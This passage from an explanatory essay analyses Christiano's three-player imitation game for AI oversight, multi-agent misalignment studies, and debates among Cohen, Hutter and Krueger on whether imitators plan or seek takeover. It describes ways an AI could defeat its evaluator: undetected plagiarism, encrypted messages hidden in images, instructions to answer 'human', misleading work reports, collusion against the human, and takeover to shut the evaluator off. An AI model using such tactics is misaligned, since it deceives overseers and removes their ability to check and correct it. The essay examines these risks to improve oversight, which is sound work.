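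They also tried to estimate the four measures from samples of play in random games, using 100 games of each of several sizes. Alignment was much easier to estimate than capability, because a sample of payoffs shows whether two players like the same outcomes. Estimating capability requires comparing the outcomes the agents reached with others they might have reached. To separate individual from collective capability, an observer has to see the agents act both alone and together, so a company that tests each assistant only on its own would miss their collective capability.

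### What happens with people and language models

Few experiments with human participants have paired one person with two AIs. *What Types of Human-AI Teams Exist?* (Hughes and Habli, 2026) reviewed 54 experimental studies of human-AI teams from before April 2025. In 34, one human worked with one AI. Only six had one human with two AIs, and four of those also tested two humans with one AI. The tasks in these six were a word-guessing game, collecting goods in a simulated supermarket, the video game Rocket League, allocating resources after a disaster and, in two studies, aerial reconnaissance.

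None of the 54 studies deliberately gave the humans and the AIs opposing views, so they provide little evidence about what a person does when two assistants have slightly different goals. In *How to Steer Your Multi-Agent System* (2026), participants used two versions of a tool to plan work for a group of language models. One version let them comment on particular parts of a plan and reorganise it at a high level. The study compares ways of directing AI agents, which would matter to an overseer who wants to assign the paperclips to A, but it doesn't vary the agents' goals.

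Experiments without people are more common, and several have found that groups of language models behave differently from the individual models in them. In *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies* (2026), 50 copies of one model each supported one of two opinions. At each step, one randomly chosen copy learned what the others supported and stated its own choice. With some models and pairs of opinions, but not all, groups that moved towards one opinion from an even split could settle on the other if enough copies supported it at the start. This looks like the coordination problem on a larger scale, with two stable outcomes and the initial split determining which one the group reaches.

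*Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (2025) reports that coordination can strengthen or reverse a bias, or create one when the individual models have none. "Misalignment" means something weaker in these two studies than in Conitzer's example, since a group that departs from its members' usual opinion hasn't necessarily harmed anyone.

*AI Organizations are More Effective but Less Aligned than Individual Agents* (2026) used a setting closer to an assistant's work, giving each agent a role in an organisation with a business goal. The title summarises the result. These results do not prove that perfectly aligned agents would fail together. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026), which argues that aligning individual models is not enough for a safe society, concedes that no study it discusses established that the agents were perfectly aligned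 before they interacted.

*Aligning AI Teams* (2026) studied cooperative teams of models that behaved less safely than the same model did alone. A likely cause is that each agent kept to its own role, so none took responsibility for the safety of the whole. Having the agents review each other's work or giving them a group chat did not reliably help. The most reliable remedy was to have a coordinating agent write down the safety requirements for the whole system and to give one team member the task and the authority to enforce them.

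In Conitzer's service, such a lead would need the power to reject a low-quality part, and a payoff that doesn't include the bonus.

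## Where the three-player imitation game breaks down

Meeting halfway doesn't need an AI that shares the human's goals, because the imitator only has to pass for the human. But the game can fail in several ways that the designer may not notice. The only measure of progress during training is the evaluator's accuracy, and any given level of accuracy has more than one explanation.

| Evaluator's accuracy after long training | Harmless explanation | Worrying explanation |
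|---|---|---|
| About 50% | The imitator works as well as the overseer | The imitator does worse in a way the evaluator can't see |
| Close to 100% | The players need more time | They share no acceptable method, or the overseer can't find it |
| Below 50% | Training is going in circles, as GANs often do | The imitator has learned to mislead the evaluator |

### Copying a picture is easier than catching the copy

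Christiano uses the example of drawing an original picture. The overseer draws one, while the imitator changes a few details of an existing picture. The imitator needs only that one picture, but the evaluator might have to compare the result with every picture in existence, so it could miss the copy even if it were much more capable than the imitator.

Taylor describes a similar problem with novels, where an AI could plagiarise a book and reword it just enough to defeat a text search. A reader comparing the two books would notice immediately, but would first have to know which book had been copied. In a more extreme example, an AI asked for pictures of cats hides encrypted messages in the finest details of the images, which would look random anyway. Without the recipient's private key, an evaluator has no effective way to detect the messages, however intelligent it is.

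Christiano argues that a stable outcome means good work, but this assumes that the evaluator can learn to tell success from failure. If the evaluator can't recognise plagiarism, the game can settle at 50 per cent with an imitator that plagiarises every time.

Even an evaluator that can check a few sources does little to discourage the imitator from copying. Suppose there are a million pictures and the evaluator can compare each drawing with 100 of them, chosen at random. It catches one copy in 10,000 and otherwise has to guess, so it is right 50.005 per cent of the time. The imitator loses an average of only 0.0001 points per round by copying. Originality is therefore the better strategy in theory, but the difference is too small to have much effect on a learning algorithm.

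Saunders, in *Improbable Oversight, An Attempt at Informed Oversight*, suggests making the penalty larger as detection becomes rarer. If the evaluator catches about one copy in 10,000 and the designer deducts 10,000 points for each one caught, an imitator that copies loses about one point per round on average. Saunders designed the method for an AI whose work a supervisor rates directly, but it also fits this game. It works only if some piece of evidence would always expose the offence and the AI correctly understands the penalty. An imitator that learns only from experience would have to copy about 10,000 times on average before its first penalty.

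Large penalties also have side effects. An AI can't rule out that its essay resembles a book it has never read. Saunders expects such an AI to write about an obscure blog post rather than Shakespeare, because fewer books could match the result. It would also prefer work where plagiarism would be hard to find. The designer could reduce these effects by adjusting each penalty to the chance of catching that offence, but this chance is hard to estimate.

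### Why the evaluator can't look inside the imitator

A supervisor who rates an AI's work directly could ask to see how the AI produced it. If the AI looked at a particular painting while drawing, the supervisor can compare the drawing with that painting. This is harder if the AI memorised the painting during training, because there is no record of the AI looking at anything. The reference page *informed oversight* adds that the supervisor has to understand something about how the AI thinks.

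The evaluator in meeting halfway can't see a record of the imitator's internal activity. It has to guess who made each picture, and a record of a neural network's activity would show that a machine did. The imitator would then lose every round whatever it drew, so it would have no incentive to draw something original.

The two players could instead each write a report on how they worked. Taylor discusses a version of this idea for direct supervision, in which an AI submits a report with its work, such as a list of the books a story draws on. But an AI that wants a high rating has a reason to leave out the book it copied. It is also unclear what the report should cover, since the designer may not have thought of every offence. In the imitation game, the imitator does best by writing the report the overseer would have written. The overseer would truthfully say that the picture was original,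 so the imitator would say so too.

A more promising reply is to inspect the imitator outside the game. An inspector who knows which picture is the imitator's could examine the imitator's internal workings and deduct points for copying, without telling the evaluator. The imitator would then be working partly for the inspector's approval, which would bring back some of the weaknesses of approval-directed systems.

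The inspector would also need much better tools than researchers have now. The research plan of the Alignment Research Center (ARC), which Christiano founded, includes as an optional part one such tool, which would determine whether a model's outputs look good "for the right reasons". But the plan depends on several components that researchers have not yet made work.

In the meantime, a designer could test for plagiarism on a small scale by training the imitator on only 1,000 pictures and comparing everything it draws with all of them. This could reveal a habit of copying, though it wouldn't prove that the imitator draws original pictures when it has a million to copy from.

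### The overseer may not find a method the AI can copy

A doctor may recognise a rash at a glance but have no idea how to turn that skill into steps an AI can follow. In a later essay, Christiano acknowledged that finding a method within an AI's abilities may be much harder than doing the task. Finding one may require a deep understanding of what the AI can and can't do. He wrote that it's "not at all clear" if meeting halfway can work, though he still counted experiments with it among three especially promising research directions.

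To find out whether the evaluator keeps winning for this reason or because no shared method exists, the designer could ask several people with different habits to play. One success would prove that a shared method exists, but even ten failures would be only weak evidence that none does.

The imitator has a similar burden. Taylor points out that an AI may need a detailed psychological model of an engineer to imitate that engineer designing a new jet engine, and that learning engineering directly might be much easier. A commenter on Michael Cohen's post *Just Imitate Humans?* raised the same worry, arguing that an AI with a goal can ignore whatever doesn't matter to that goal, while an imitator has to reproduce even irrelevant quirks, such as someone changing a decision because a picture stirred up a memory.

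Cohen replied that an imitator only has to model people in the situations they will face. He also expected its remaining errors to affect quirks more than anything important to the task. Meeting halfway weakens this second reply, because the evaluator earns points for noticing quirks too. But the overseer can deliberately drop a quirk the imitator can't learn.

### Building up from a weak start

Even when the overseer finds a shared method, the result may be weaker than either player. Christiano proposes bootstrapping, which means teaching in stages and using the AI from each stage to help with the next.

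1. The overseer summarises a few documents in a plain style, and an imitator learns to write such summaries.
2. The imitator summarises all 200 documents. The overseer, who had no time to read them all, uses the summaries to write a chapter about one kind of fault.
3. A new imitator learns to write such chapters, and the overseer combines several of them into a report.
4. Another imitator learns to write whole reports.

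The overlap in the players' abilities grows at each stage because the overseer has more help and the new imitator learns from more ambitious work. But the players must share some ability at the start. If one can only walk and the other can only crawl, the first stage produces no assistant.

On Arbital, Christiano describes bootstrapping as somewhat more subtle for meeting halfway than for approval-directed systems, and is less certain how often it would work. He doesn't explain the difference, but one likely reason is that an overseer who gives approval only has to recognise good work, while an overseer in meeting halfway also has to produce it in a form the next imitator can copy. The evaluator has to improve too, since mistakes are harder to spot in a chapter than in a paragraph. If each stage had a 90 per cent chance of success, all ten stages of a ten-stage process would succeed only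 about 35 per cent of the time.

Cohen noticed another gap in schemes where an AI imitates a human who has AI assistants. As the human becomes a manager, the new demonstrations show only how to manage, not how to do smaller jobs such as making a good spreadsheet for a manager to read. In the example, the summaries might never get better than they were at the first stage. The overseer could occasionally go back to demonstrating the smaller jobs, but this would take more human time.

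If a new imitator did no better than the previous one, the designer would notice that bootstrapping had stalled but couldn't tell from this which player was limiting the others.

### Is it the worst of both worlds?

Christiano hoped to combine the advantages of approval and imitation. Cohen replied in *Just Imitate Humans?* that training an AI to do only what both players can do seemed more like "the worst of both worlds", or at least no better than plain imitation.

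Cohen is right that the intersection can't exceed either player's abilities, but plain imitation is even more limited because the AI can learn only from what the human happens to do. When the players meet halfway, the AI can learn from anything the human could acceptably do. These options normally include the human's usual method, so accommodation can add shared methods, such as slow stacking, without removing any.

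The objection is stronger when the AI can already copy the human's usual method. The overseer then gains nothing by changing that method and might lose quality. A designer should therefore try plain imitation first and use the game, which takes more resources, only where imitation fails.

Cohen's post also suggests exceeding human limits without bootstrapping, by running many copies of an imitator, each much faster than a person. At 100 times human speed, an imitator would finish eight hours of work in about five minutes. Running many fast copies would work equally well with an imitator produced by meeting halfway, so it isn't a reason to prefer plain imitation.

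Speed makes human checks harder. Cohen conceded that people couldn't read everything such a system had read, and withdrew his suggestion that it could learn new skills from a textbook. He thought it could still do other tasks well if people reviewed only its last hundred or so actions and observations.

### Tampering with the evaluator

Cohen also objected that the imitator has an incentive to take over the world and shut off the evaluator. He soon added that he had ascribed too much agency to the imitator if it works like the generator in a current GAN. But he wasn't sure whether the incentive might reappear with a different kind of evaluator.

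Even a perfect imitator of the overseer has something to gain by tampering. It fools the evaluator half the time, for an average payoff of 0, but it would average 1 if it were able to make the evaluator guess wrong every time.

The pause before each check blocks the most dramatic route, but the evaluator still has to read the proposed action. If the evaluator is a language model, a document could contain a phrase that confuses it or an instruction to answer "human". The imitator can find such tricks without planning to. In the language-model experiment with a frozen discriminator, the student found one when it began to write extremely long answers.

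The clearest warning sign is evaluator accuracy that stays below 50 per cent. An evaluator should do no worse than chance against a perfect copy, so an imitator that consistently keeps accuracy below that level is doing something other than copying. The designer can retrain the evaluator and keep a second one that never contributes to the imitator's score. If the second evaluator easily recognises outputs that fool the first, the imitator has probably learned to exploit a weakness in the first.

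The imitator and the evaluator might also coordinate against the human, which would remove the competition that the design relies on.

### Would an imitator make plans of its own?

An imitator that tampered with the world outside the game would need to plan. In *Imitation learning considered unsafe?*, Krueger (2019) argues that an AI trained on human decisions may learn to plan because people plan when they make decisions. It probably won't learn exactly the same process. For instance, a person may plan over a limited period, while the AI learns to plan without that limit.

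Suppose a shopkeeper plans one month ahead. A planner that wanted to protect the shop forever might order the same stock in most weeks, so it would be hard to tell the two apart from the shop's records. But the second planner would have a reason to gather money and power. Krueger says he is quite uncertain how much this matters. The AI's mistakes may be harmless, and designers might be able to restrict it to models that don't plan.

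Cohen and Hutter defended imitation in *AI Magazine* in November 2025. They argued that no human has ever gained total control over humanity, and that very few would accept human extinction if they did. An AI that took control and let everyone die would therefore be an extremely poor copy of a human.

Cohen and Hutter reply to Krueger that a learner must explain all its training data. Assuming that people act like people in most situations but plan perfectly in a few would be cumbersome. Even very thorough human effort, such as agonising over a paper for hours, looks nothing like taking over the world to ensure success.

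Cohen and Hutter also answer the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, who argues that an AI able to simulate human planning must contain a planner. They agree that it may, but see no reason why anything would carry out the planner's plans. An imitator might simulate someone planning to order computers by email without sending any emails itself.

Deceptive alignment is a harder case. Cohen and Hutter argue that during training, a deceptive planner hidden in the network would only need to approve the output of whatever part imitates the human. Since "a rock could do that", they expect training to replace the planner with something simpler. They rely less on this argument than on their others because it depends on how the network is built.

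Cohen and Hutter's case is strongest for an AI that learns by predicting human actions. In meeting halfway, the imitator instead produces its own outputs and earns points for fooling the evaluator, which usually means training it by reinforcement learning when the output is text. Cohen and Hutter contrast imitators with reinforcement learners, which designers train for competence rather than human-likeness. Meeting halfway falls between the two because it uses a reward to make the AI human-like. The basic argument still applies if the evaluator can recognise a takeover, but the argument about hidden planners is less secure.

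A good evaluator would offer some protection. It would easily notice that the overseer wouldn't seize a laboratory by force. To catch a subtler plan, it might need access to the imitator's internal workings, but that access would reveal who wrote the plan. Krueger also doubts that designers will have a nearly ideal evaluator by the time they need one.

The human data also can't show what an ordinary person would do with complete power over everyone else, because nobody has observed it. Some people might use that power badly. Few would want everyone dead, which is enough for Cohen and Hutter's basic argument, but a design that avoids human extinction could still copy a human's worst behaviour.

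An AI that is safe because it imitates can become unsafe if it is later trained with rewards for results. A common precaution is to penalise the AI for behaving too differently from a trusted model that only predicts. Cohen, Hutter and colleagues (2025) say that all leading language models at the time combined reinforcement learning with this penalty. Their paper *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* shows that the precaution can fail when the trusted model is a Bayesian predictor, which weighs possible explanations by how well they fit the data.

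### When the AI is more capable than the human

In Christiano's main examples, the AI can't do what the human does. AI systems now outperform people at many tasks, and for those tasks the human's abilities may set the limit.

| Who is more capable | What limits the intersection | What the overseer has to do |
|---|---|---|
| The human | The AI's abilities | Find a simpler way to work |
| Each in different respects | The abilities they share | Search for a common method |
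| The AI in every respect | The human's abilities | Improve, probably with AI help |

Suppose that in the video game the imitator could score 1,500 points but the overseer can never score more than 1,000. The evaluator learns that any higher score comes from a machine, so the imitator does best by scoring like the overseer. Accommodation doesn't help, because the overseer would have to play better rather than give something up. The evaluator's accuracy settles at 50 per cent, which doesn't reflect the lost 500 points.

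Extra time can raise the human's limit. When checking a deployed system, the overseer might spend two days on a decision the imitator made in a second. The imitator then has to match two days of careful work, which may be a high enough standard for reviewing a contract. But more time won't help with a task the overseer has no idea how to do.

For such tasks, the overseer needs AI assistants from the beginning. Using earlier imitators would be more cautious, but they start at or below human level and may improve slowly. More powerful assistants could help immediately, but the overseer might then demonstrate work they can't judge, and a persuasive assistant could pass on its own aims through those demonstrations.

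A stronger evaluator also creates problems. It might recognise the overseer from a writing rhythm that no person would notice or know how to change. An equally capable imitator can learn to imitate that rhythm, but it then uses its ability to copy human habits instead of improving the work. The overseer may also be unable to follow the evaluator's explanations.

A design that holds AI to human level also has to compete with designs that don't. In *Just Imitate Humans?*, Cohen acknowledged that all serious AI developers would have to agree to stick to imitation, and called this challenge neither trivial nor hopeless. But Cohen and colleagues observed in 2025 that the leading language models were already reinforcement learners. So the commenter who doubted that imitation could compete was right that developers wouldn't wait for accurate human imitators before building other powerful systems.

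The human limit matters less where people want a human standard. A company might want an AI to answer complaints as its best employee would, or to pass a decision to a manager whenever that employee would. The company would lose little by limiting the AI to what that employee could do.
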